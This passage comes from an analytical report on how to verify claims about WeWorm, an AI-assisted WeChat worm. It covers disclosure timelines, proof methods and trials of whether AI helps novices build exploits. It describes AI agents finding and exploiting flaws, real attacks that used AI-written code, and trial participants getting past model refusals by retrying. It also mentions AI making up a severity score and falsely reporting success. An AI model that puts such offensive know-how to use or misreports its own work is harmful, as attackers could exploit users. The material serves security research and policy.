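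The gap before 3 September is harder to explain. Calif had a working Android exploit on 30 July but, by its own timeline, didn't share it for another 35 days. Tencent said as late as 26 August that it was still assessing the issue, and a working exploit might have shown it sooner how serious the flaw was. But someone could steal any extra copy while the exploit still worked. Calif doesn't say which consideration guided it, whether Tencent asked for the exploit earlier, or what proof the July report contained.

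The order of events also affects how much Tencent's confirmation proves. Tencent's servers were already blocking the exploits when it received them. A day later, it confirmed that an attacker could run commands remotely, so it had either tested the exploits on an internal system without the block or been persuaded by Calif's written analysis. A successful test would be much stronger evidence, but neither company has said which happened.

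### Whether Calif needed to build the worm

Calif says it published its findings to raise public awareness. Software makers sometimes dismiss flaws that nobody has managed to exploit, but a working attack is hard to ignore. PHP's developers knew about the problem behind PHP2Shell for two years but didn't treat it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Duong says people had considered this type of flaw too hard to exploit, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*, but Calif's working exploits proved them wrong.

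This is a strong argument for building an exploit but a weaker one for building a worm. Calif could take over both kinds of phone by 2 August, nine days before it finished the worm. The worm probably didn't speed up Tencent's response because, according to the timeline, Calif sent Tencent nothing more until after the exploit had stopped working.

The better argument for the worm is that it warned the public. The New York Times covered it, and Calif briefed White House officials. A flaw in WeChat's call handling would probably have received much less attention without a worm. The demonstration also showed that an attacker could use one captured account to capture the next, although an expert could have predicted this from the exploit alone.

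However, Calif itself warned that "one lab accident" or a stolen half-finished version could release something like WeWorm. That could have happened at Calif's own lab during the 17 days between finishing the worm and confirming the block. WeWorm can only call people on a friend list, so Calif could have greatly reduced the risk of an accident by using test accounts that had only each other as friends. It hasn't said whether it did, and that precaution wouldn't have protected against theft. If AI really has cut the work of building a worm to about a week, many more labs can now take the same risk.

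For Java4Shell, Calif later offered a lesser proof that outsiders can still use. Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) reports that Calif released only a program that checks whether a given combination of Java version and processor has the fault. Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that Calif is keeping its exploits for particular products private until users have updated.

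VulnCheck reproduced the fault within about a day. It found that crashing an affected server was trivial but running commands on one was much harder. This confirmed part of Calif's claim and qualified the rest, which no outsider has been able to do for WeWorm. A public test program would not have worked as well for WeWorm, because it would have been dangerous before Tencent's block and useless afterwards. But Calif could have given one to a few independent experts in August.

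Existing norms mostly concern how much proof a report needs. Anthropic requires reports to its bug bounty program to include a working proof of concept, partly to keep out theoretical reports written by AI. Project Zero says it reports only flaws with a demonstrated effect on security. Calif's exploits for single phones would have met either standard, so the worm went beyond what these norms require. Coordinated disclosure governs whom a researcher tells and when, but gives much less guidance on what the researcher may build in the meantime.

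### What the law requires of makers

Laws could give outsiders information that neither the researcher nor the maker chooses to publish. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The Next Web explains that a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

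This reporting duty would have revealed little about WeWorm. It took effect three days after Calif's announcement, no one is known to have exploited the flaw, and the reports go to authorities rather than the public.

From 11 December 2027, a second duty will require makers to publish information about the flaws they have fixed, including a description, the affected products, the severity and what users can do to protect themselves. This would be much more useful for checking a claim. Tencent has published almost none of this information about WeWorm. But the duty applies only once a maker has fixed a flaw, so a company that just blocks an exploit on its servers might argue that it has nothing to publish yet.

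China's 2021 rules require makers to report flaws in their products to the government and restrict what researchers may publish before a fix. A Chinese ministry may therefore learn of a flaw well before the public does. Calif's timeline doesn't show whether Tencent made such a report. Even if Tencent did, the report would be private, so readers couldn't check it.

### Two embargoes that failed

In the autumn of 2026, details of two of Calif's findings leaked before their planned release. Calif found the PHP2Shell flaws in early August during an audit that OpenAI funded. PHP's developers planned to publish on 22 October, but The Hacker News reports that a leak forced them to publish a day early.

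There was more than one leak. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant posted about the flaws on a forum after a contact said there was no embargo. Chainguard, a software security company, also released its fix more than six hours early. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, citing Politico, reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision in an interview. He said he believed attackers were already trying to use the flaws, but admitted it was unclear how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo. The PHP Foundation said he had disregarded weeks of coordinated work.

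Both sides have some evidence. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it detected an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before publication, so Lorenc was right that the secret was out. It also quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company, as saying the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The hourly rate rose at least tenfold, which supports the foundation's view that staying silent until a fix is ready still protects people. These were attempts rather than successful break-ins, and some may have come from researchers.

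Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Details may have leaked, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI and the security company Wiz each found them with AI after Calif did. If two friendly teams could rediscover the flaws within about eleven weeks, a hostile one could have too. Such rediscoveries are also good evidence that a flaw is real, because they don't depend on the first firm's word.

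In November, Calif published Java4Shell early because information about it had leaked too, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reports. Calif had already warned Google, Microsoft and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, according to Mediasat, which cites The New York Times. Warning more organisations adds possible sources of a leak, but it also gives those organisations time to prepare. Cloudflare, for example, had protection against PHP2Shell running about nine hours before the announcement.

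A leak gives outsiders something to check sooner, but some of it is unreliable. After PHP2Shell, Hackaday warned of self-published "proof-of-concept" posts whose writers seemed unsure whether their exploits worked. Some of the posts offered files for worried administrators to download. An exploit that circulates after a leak is therefore weak evidence until someone reputable has tested it.

### Who shortened the deadlines, and why

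Project Zero announced new deadlines on 13 November, and Anthropic followed three days later. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not there is a fix. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The few exceptions include flaws that attackers are already exploiting or whose details are already public.

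Project Zero gave three reasons, all of them related to AI:

- Attackers can find and exploit flaws faster, and several parties are more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo.
- Attackers can work out an exploit from a fix almost immediately, so withholding the details after a fix creates a false sense of secrecy.
- The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one.

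To look for the flaw behind WeWorm, anyone with the August updates can compare them with the previous versions of WeChat, as Calif's engineers did with Apple's Screen Sharing fix. If the updates changed the faulty code, skilled attackers may be better able than ordinary readers to find the flaw despite Calif's silence.

For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Once there is a fix, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic's explanation that a flaw "one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another".

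OpenAI also supports coordinated disclosure. It worked with Calif and PHP's developers on the planned release of PHP2Shell, and it hosts an open letter that calls for "private disclosure, and verified fixes". The letter sets out a general aim but gives no date when outsiders can expect details.

Software makers objected to a sudden change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports their concerns that Project Zero would expose unfixed flaws, and that makers would fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones or stop trying altogether. ITPro quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins warning that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

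PHP2Shell supports both sides of this argument. PHP's developers spent a long time debating how to fix the problem without breaking other people's extensions, and the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A 30-day deadline might have expired before they had a fix. But the longer embargo left time for two other teams to find the flaws and for the details to leak.

The table shows when each rule would have allowed full technical details of WeWorm to appear, counting from the report on 24 July. None of these rules binds Calif.

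| Rule | If the 21 August updates count as a fix | If they don't, and no fix follows |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 20 September | 22 October |
| Project Zero, now | 22 October | 22 October |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 22 September | 22 September |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 23 August | 23 August |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 5 October | 22 October |
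| Anthropic, serious flaws reported from 2027 | 20 September | 23 August |

Project Zero's current rule would have kept the details secret a month longer than its old one, because a quick fix no longer leads to earlier publication. Under the 30-day rule, they would have come out on 23 August, five days before Calif confirmed that Tencent's servers were blocking the exploit for everyone. Outsiders could then have checked Calif's claim in August, but attackers could have used the details against anyone who hadn't updated WeChat.

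## Verifying a claim while its details stay secret

A firm can let outsiders check parts of its claim before it publishes any technical details. The easiest way is to publish a **hash commitment**, a short fingerprint of a secret document that can later prove the document existed in the same form when the fingerprint was published.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one character gives a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work out an unknown file from its string, or to make two different files with the same string.

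Suppose a firm discovers on 1 July which tones open the faulty entry phone:

1. The firm writes a report that names the model and lists the tones.
2. It calculates the report's fingerprint and posts it publicly the same day, but keeps the report secret.
3. In October, after the manufacturer has fixed the phones, the firm publishes the report.
4. Anyone can run the same function on the report and compare the result with the July fingerprint. If the two match, this exact report existed by 1 July.

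Publishing a hash of the document takes almost no effort, and it reveals nothing as long as the document is hard to guess. If a firm hashed only the name of an app, anyone could hash the names of a thousand popular apps and look for a match. Adding a line of random characters to the document prevents this.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the report is true or who wrote it. The firm could have hashed a mistaken report, or one copied from another researcher. It could also have hashed ten contradictory reports and revealed only the one that turned out to be right, so it helps to check whether the firm posted other fingerprints without ever revealing the reports behind them. The date is only as reliable as the place where the firm posted the fingerprint, since a firm can change the dates on its own website.

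### Anthropic's sealed findings

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published fingerprints of documents about flaws and exploits that Mythos Preview had produced but they couldn't yet discuss. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They admitted in a footnote that a fingerprint proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

Anthropic then opened a public ledger of fingerprints in May. By 2 November it had 7,349 entries, most of them still sealed. *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the ledger marked 217 entries, or 3%, as fixed. That is the closest public figure to the number revealed, but it's inexact because Anthropic reveals a finding when its disclosure period ends, which isn't always when the fix comes out.

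Progress on fixing and revealing findings has been slow. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted 27 fixed and revealed findings in June, and another ten that were still sealed after the 90-day deadline. The number marked fixed reached 202 in late August, then rose by only 15 over the next two months, while the ledger more than doubled in length.

The November ledger also had 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company never removes a fingerprint, so it can't quietly delete its mistakes. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only its fingerprint and a date, and never learn what it was.

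Anthropic says that the ledger's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated the fingerprint. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. For these, a fingerprint published before the patch would prove that Anthropic already had the finding. However, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by early September, both times in bulk, so for many entries readers have to take its word for the date.

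One of the April fingerprints covered an unnamed program that runs virtual machines. The ledger now includes a flaw in Firecracker, which also runs virtual machines, and the flaw closely fits the April description. The ledger uses a longer version of the hash function, so even an identical document would have a different fingerprint there. Readers therefore need the original April document to confirm the match.

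Anthropic's choice of what to hash is the main weakness for judging the AI's role. Each ledger document has fields for the flaw's location, its discovery time, severity ratings, technical details and steps for reproducing it. The published list of fields doesn't include the AI's transcript, the hours people worked or the number of failed runs. A revealed document can therefore help confirm that a flaw was real, but it would look much the same whether the AI worked alone or an expert guided it throughout.

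### Showing the secret to a reviewer

A firm can also show its evidence to a reviewer who agrees to keep the details confidential. How much the review proves depends on who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw and what the reviewer is allowed to publish.

Vendors usually choose the reviewer. Anthropic, for example, engaged six outside security firms to reproduce its AI's findings, and by November they had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they reviewed. The firms sometimes disagree with Claude's severity ratings. In Anthropic's published comparison, they agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings, but most of their changes were small. They rated 1,411 of 1,868 findings high or critical, almost the same as Claude's 1,430.

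Maintainers disagreed with Claude much more. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. The previous comparison used different findings, so the two levels of disagreement are only roughly comparable. Maintainers may want to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know how people use it. The gap is a good reason to have at least one reviewer the vendor didn't choose, such as a government institute or an expert acceptable to both the vendor and the software's maker.

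The reviewer needs different material for each part of the claim:

- **Whether the attack works:** the exploit itself, and phones or computers that the reviewer bought.
- **What the AI did:** complete transcripts of every AI session, including the failures, along with the harness and any instruction files, such as Calif's skills.
- **How long it took:** dated logs, people's hours and the AI company's bills.

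Public accounts of Vinh Nguyen's review of WeWorm don't say which of these he had.

The vendor and reviewer should agree before the review that the reviewer may publish a verdict whatever the result. If the vendor can block publication, the public will hear only about favorable reviews. This invented verdict reveals a lot without helping an attacker: "We made 30 calls to phones we had bought, and the exploit worked 27 times. We read 140 session transcripts, in which people corrected the AI 11 times. We did not check the time figures."

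Confidential review takes days of an expert's time and creates another copy of the exploit that someone could steal. Its main weakness is that the vendor supplies the evidence, so a reviewer who reads 140 transcripts can't easily tell whether the vendor left out another 60.

### Giving the system a fresh target

In a sealed re-run, an independent evaluator chooses a new target and keeps it secret until the test starts, then gives it to the vendor's AI system. The evaluator times the test and records everything the AI and the vendor's staff do. The vendor doesn't have to reveal anything about the original flaw.

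Help Net Security notes that Anthropic itself designed and ran the test of Mythos Preview on Firefox, and that nobody independent has replicated it. An evaluator could replicate it by choosing flaws that the model can't have seen in training and deciding in advance how many attempts to allow.

For WeWorm, the evaluator could choose another messaging app, with its maker's permission, and give similar parts of it to Calif's engineers with their AI, to the AI working alone with its skills, and to comparable engineers without AI. Comparing the results would give some idea of how much the engineers contribute and how much time the AI saves.

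Sealed re-runs are expensive because the evaluator has to find or build suitable targets, and the vendor has to spend days or weeks on work it can't sell. The result can also mislead. A few targets aren't enough to estimate the success rate well, the evaluator may choose ones that are much easier or harder than the original, and the vendor may have switched to a newer model since its announcement. A re-run tests whether the system can do this kind of work, but it can't establish what happened in the original project.

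### Proving an exploit without showing it

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a burglar says he knows the tones that make an entry phone unlock its door. You could test him by locking him in a soundproof room whose only door has an identical phone. If he walks out, he must know the tones, and you haven't learned them because you couldn't hear them.

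A researcher can prove that a software exploit works without revealing it. She starts with the faulty program and a test for success, such as whether an outsider has gained control. She runs the exploit privately and produces a mathematical proof, which anyone can check, that every step followed the computer's rules and that the exploit passed the test. In SC Media, Josh Baron of DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, compared software to a circuit that outputs one if the exploit works and zero if it doesn't. The researcher proves that she has an input that produces a one.

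DARPA paid for much of the early work on zero-knowledge proofs of exploits. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) announced a four-year effort by the security company and Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green to build tools for these proofs. DARPA (2021) describes a team that unlocked a smart lock by exploiting its processor, then proved that the exploit worked without revealing how.

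Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cheesecloth* why they wanted to prove that a flaw exists while keeping its details secret. Publishing a flaw can endanger users, but telling only the software's maker lets the maker ignore it. The researchers produced such proofs for Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, and for a flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed that these proofs are also practical for real processors without a program's source code, which outsiders rarely have for an app like WeChat.

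Proving every step takes a lot of computation. In Perez's *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability*, an early system needed 30 seconds to prove an exploit that ran for 1,000 instructions, and about six minutes for one that ran for 12,000. At that rate, proving a billion instructions, which a phone can execute in about a second, would take almost a year and produce a proof of about 90 terabytes. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that the company's proofs became orders of magnitude faster between 2020 and 2024. Even if proving were a hundred times faster, the billion-instruction proof would still take three or four days.

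A harder problem is deciding how much of the system the proof should cover. The proofs by Cuéllar and colleagues covered known flaws in old versions of single programs, whereas WeWorm involved two kinds of phone and Tencent's servers. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which demonstrates a flaw in isolation, from a proof of exploitability, which demonstrates a complete attack on a deployed system. A proof that covered only WeChat's call-handling code would be a proof of vulnerability, because a protection elsewhere on the phone might still stop the attack. The technique suits blockchain programs better. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that the proof can use the same rules as the live network, so an exploit that works in the proof should also work there.

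The best-known use of the technique in 2026 came in March, when Google said it had designed a more efficient circuit for breaking the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies. The circuit is essentially a program for a future quantum computer. Google withheld the circuit and published a zero-knowledge proof that it existed. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls this the first responsible disclosure of a new vulnerability by zero-knowledge proof, though Succinct supplied the proof software and benefits from the claim.

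Two weeks later, Trail of Bits forged a better result. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how flaws in Google's program for checking circuits let Trail of Bits hide the resources its own circuit used. The forged proof reported none of the most resource-intensive operations, although the circuit used almost six million, and Google's verification code accepted it. Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says the forgery doesn't affect Google's scientific claims. But anyone relying on a zero-knowledge proof also has to trust the software behind it. In November, *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reported 14 previously unknown flaws in proof systems of the same general kind. The maintainers have fixed all 14.

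PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others reproduced and improved the circuits in about two months. Craig Gidney, who worked on the Google paper, writes that "we didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". After the reproduction, readers no longer had to rely on the proof.

### Committing the logs and targets in advance

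Most of these methods were designed to show that a flaw or exploit is real, so they do little to check a claim about how AI changed the work.

| Method | Does the attack work? | What did the AI do? | How long did it take? | How much time did AI save? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the final report | Testable once the report is public | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Confidential review | Yes, if the reviewer runs the exploit | Yes, with complete transcripts | Yes, with dated logs | No, without a baseline |
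| Sealed re-run | On the new target only | On the new target only | On the new target only | Only with a group working without AI |
| Zero-knowledge proof | For the software it covers | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Logs and targets committed in advance | No evidence | Yes, once somebody reads the logs | Yes, once somebody reads the logs | No, without a baseline |

To support a claim about AI's share or speed, a firm should start making commitments before the AI starts work:

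1. The firm writes a plan that lists the targets, the models, the harness, the people involved and what will count as finished. It publishes the plan's fingerprint, and says openly how many targets are on the list.
2. Every day, it saves the prompts, the AI's output and people's hours in a file and publishes the file's fingerprint. Each file also includes the previous day's fingerprint, so rewriting Tuesday's log later would change the fingerprint for Wednesday and every day after it.
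3. If it adds or abandons a target, it records the change in that day's log and updates the public count.
4. At the end, it reports the result for every target and gives the logs to a reviewer. It can publish them once users are safe.

An independent organisation should keep the public register. Medical researchers similarly register trials before they recruit patients, so that failed trials can't disappear from the record. If Calif had registered WeWorm this way, readers would know how many apps it tried, and a reviewer could give a date instead of "sometime in July".

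Committing in advance can also slightly improve a weak baseline. Before starting, the firm could ask several outside experts how long each target would take without AI, and include their answers in the plan. These would still be guesses, but nobody could adjust them after seeing the result to make it look better.

Making the fingerprints takes almost no effort, but keeping complete logs takes discipline, and the firm has to protect them because they may contain a working exploit. A dishonest firm could do some of the work before the official start. For example, an engineer could find a flaw on Monday, register the app on Tuesday and credit the AI with finding the flaw on Wednesday. The security firm doesn't control the AI company's usage records, so they would help expose unlogged AI sessions, but they wouldn't help if the firm ran a downloaded model on its own computers or if the engineer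 had found the flaw by hand.

It is too late to do this for WeWorm. If Calif published a fingerprint of its logs now, it would prove only that the logs exist now, but any later changes to them before Calif's conference talk would be detectable. A reviewer could then compare the logs with usage records from any AI companies whose models Calif used in July and August.

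## Judging what the demo says about real attackers

Even a complete, independently checked log of the WeWorm project would show only what Calif's engineers did with AI. Calif also claims that AI is putting such capabilities "in the hands of less skilled actors". That claim matters much more to the public than whether a security firm saved a few weeks, and it needs different evidence.

### Faster experts, capable novices and AI acting alone

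AI could help an expert build an exploit faster than they could without it. It could let a novice do something they couldn't do before. Or it could carry out an attack with a person doing little more than starting it.

A demo by specialists is direct evidence only about whether AI speeds up experts, and even that requires a baseline for how long the work takes them without AI. WeWorm is weak evidence of what AI can do alone, because Calif's team supervised the work throughout. An AI that could do the whole job alone would let novices do it too, but it would have to set up the tools and catch its own false reports of success.

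AI that only speeds up experts could still be dangerous. If 200 experts each build four exploits a year, making them five times as fast would add 3,200 a year. Enabling 5% of 20,000 novices to build one exploit each would add only 1,000. However, most of the experts presumably work for governments or companies that don't want a worm loose on the internet, while the novices may have no such employer to restrain them.

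That worry has a precedent. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) note that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks.

Experts can also pass on some of their knowledge in files. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with a skill for Claude that condenses more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases. If somebody stole the skills that guided Calif's AI, a novice could start with part of what Calif's engineers know. It would take a trial to find out whether the novice could use it.

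### How an uplift trial works

To measure uplift, researchers have to show that AI caused the difference in what people can do. For exploit building, a trial could work like this:

1. The researchers recruit people and test their skill, so that "novice" has a definite meaning.
2. They choose tasks that few people can do unaided but that some might manage with AI.
3. Within each skill level, they decide at random who gets AI. Everyone has the same time limit and the same ordinary tools.
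4. Before the trial starts, they name one primary outcome, such as the share of people who produce a working exploit within the limit.
5. They count everybody at the end, including those who gave up.

The primary outcome matters because a trial that measures many things can find an effect by chance. If AI made no difference, a researcher who tested 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect.

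Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition that compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The article describes the results as possibly the largest "controlled" dataset of its kind, but teams chose which group to enter. The teams that chose AI may have been more experienced or more eager.

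Hack The Box, which hosted the competition, reports that AI teams' advantage in solving challenges peaked at 3.89 times at medium difficulty and fell to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Elite AI teams also finished challenges three to four times as fast. The top teams' results are relevant to a firm like Calif, but 5% of 120 is only six teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

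Case studies have a more basic problem when they lack a comparison without AI. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a researcher with no hacking experience used an AI agent to solve four of five challenges. This was a good result, since only one of four competitors had solved the fifth. But the researcher had a background in systems engineering and didn't attempt the challenges without AI, so nobody knows how many of the four they could have solved alone.

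### What the trials found

The most relevant trial is one RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use leading AI models of the time, and the rest could not. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges leading to a complete attack. The chains covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND says its estimates of AI's effect on completing the chains are generally not statistically significant. The trial may have been too small to show whether AI helped. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups could be about 20 points either way. The 18-point gain would then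 be consistent with anything from no benefit to a gain of nearly 40 points.

Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. This is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 didn't turn most novices into capable attackers within the eight hours allowed. They could still have helped in small ways that don't show up when nearly everyone fails the task. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, and RAND interprets this benefit as a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going.

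Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't statistically significant, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their slow times would make AI look less useful than it was.

A smaller experiment found a clearer benefit for novices. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to figure out how two unfamiliar programs worked. Each person had AI for one program, chosen at random, but not the other. Two graders scored the written explanations from 0 to 8, and the researchers divided each score by the minutes taken.

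AI raised the novices' average from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of about 98% before rounding, and made no significant difference to the experts. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain because another passage gives their rate without AI as 0.06, which would make it only about 17%. The novices reported two years' experience on average, so they weren't beginners. Most importantly, they had to understand code and explain how to defeat it, but they couldn't run the programs or test an exploit.

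There appears to be no published trial of people building a zero-click exploit or a worm. Halstead and Righetti come close to specifying one. They define an "elite exploit" as one that spreads without user interaction, runs commands with high privileges and works against widely used software. They would count AI's uplift as serious if it let 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, build such an exploit in three months of full-time work. WeWorm might not qualify as an elite exploit, because it took over WeChat accounts rather than whole phones.

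Testing that threshold directly would take a lot of labour. Suppose 2% of such hackers would succeed without AI and 25% with it. A trial would need about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If all 80 worked for three months, that would be 20 years of labour. A shorter trial could give people a known flaw in an old version of an app and a few weeks to exploit it. That would leave out the search for a flaw but would test a step that may still stop most novices.

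### What two real attacks show

Real attacks involve actual criminals and targets, which is an advantage over trials. But they have no control group, and investigators usually have to infer what the AI did.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had, for the first time, caught an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The exploit was a script for bypassing two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use it on many targets at once, but they would still have needed valid passwords.

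Google had no record of a conversation with an AI, so it judged from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, an unusual number of teaching-style comments and a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. It had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. The style is good evidence that AI wrote at least part of the script, since an experienced criminal has little reason to invent a severity score.

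It is weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked AI to write the code. Google's other argument is that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption about trust that the developer wrote into the program. Language models are good at noticing this kind of error, and traditional scanners often miss it. It is therefore plausible that AI found the flaw, but human researchers find such errors too.

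The case offers little evidence about novices, because Google describes the group as prominent cybercriminals. Google also gives no start date and no comparison, so we can't tell from this case whether AI sped up the work. SiliconANGLE (2026) called it the first confirmed case of its kind, which is stronger than Google's wording.

Amazon has better evidence about skill. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attackers left their AI-written plans, code and notes on an unprotected server, so Amazon could read about their failures as well as their successes.

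They got in through management pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. At several organisations they then stole the complete database of login credentials. But they mostly failed when they tried to exploit known flaws in other systems, often because the owners had installed the fixes. Amazon says they couldn't compile custom exploits, debug failed ones or improvise when a plan went wrong.

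These are the skills somebody would need to build WeWorm. The case is therefore good evidence that people with low to medium skill can use AI in damaging attacks. It is also some evidence that they still couldn't use it to build difficult exploits in early 2026, though more capable models have come out since.

AWS also says working on this scale would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team. The attackers averaged about 15 firewalls a day, but criminals had tools for scanning the internet and guessing passwords long before language models. AWS doesn't say how many firewalls a similar group would have reached with those tools alone, so its comparison has the same weakness as Calif's "months".

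### What stands between a demo and harm

An attacker who wants to repeat something like WeWorm still faces several obstacles:

- **Access to capable models.** Half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. That slows people down without necessarily stopping them. Google also reports a trade in anonymous access to premium models, and open models have no such gatekeeper.
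- **Reliability.** An exploit has to work outside the lab. SiliconANGLE reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit that Google found. Even WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, according to Halstead and Righetti.
- **Detection.** A worm that makes millions of unusual calls gives WeChat's operators a lot to notice. An attacker who stays quiet may last longer but will reach fewer people.
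- **Patching.** Tencent could block WeWorm for everyone on its own servers. Many home devices have no such central protection, and their owners may never install an update.
- **Motive.** A thief may prefer a few profitable break-ins to a worm that attracts every police force in the world. A vandal or a state at war may not. Experts in Halstead and Righetti's survey disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a destructive worm.

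A more capable AI could help an attacker make an exploit both reliable and harder to detect, so these obstacles are neither independent nor fixed. Tencent blocked the exploit before Calif announced it, so the lack of known attacks using WeWorm is weak evidence about whether criminals could have built something similar.

### The case against waiting for proof

The RAND trial shows how quickly good evidence can go out of date. RAND finished testing people in January 2026 and published the results on 28 May. By April, Sperisen and colleagues had already given the same challenges to Claude Code running two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts without any real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

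The paper concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do the same. That is probably right for these challenges, but the paper didn't test it with novices. The AI also once used progress a different model had left on a target, so at least one result may reflect a head start. The test is still strong evidence that AI acting alone had improved dramatically since the trial, at least on targets built to be breakable.

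Forecasts also became outdated. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the threshold for elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) expected it in 2029. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. They estimate that crossing the threshold would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major destructive worm. With only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, this estimate is rough at best, but even $1 billion a year would justify a lot of preparation.

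Nicolas Papernot, who led the University of Toronto team behind the AI-driven worm, favours acting early. In an AFP interview carried by The Standard, he points out that such a worm can also use weaknesses that aren't software bugs, such as reused passwords and badly configured databases. He expects attackers to become interested in old laptops and small shops that were never worth a person's time. He adds that a human still has to launch the worm.

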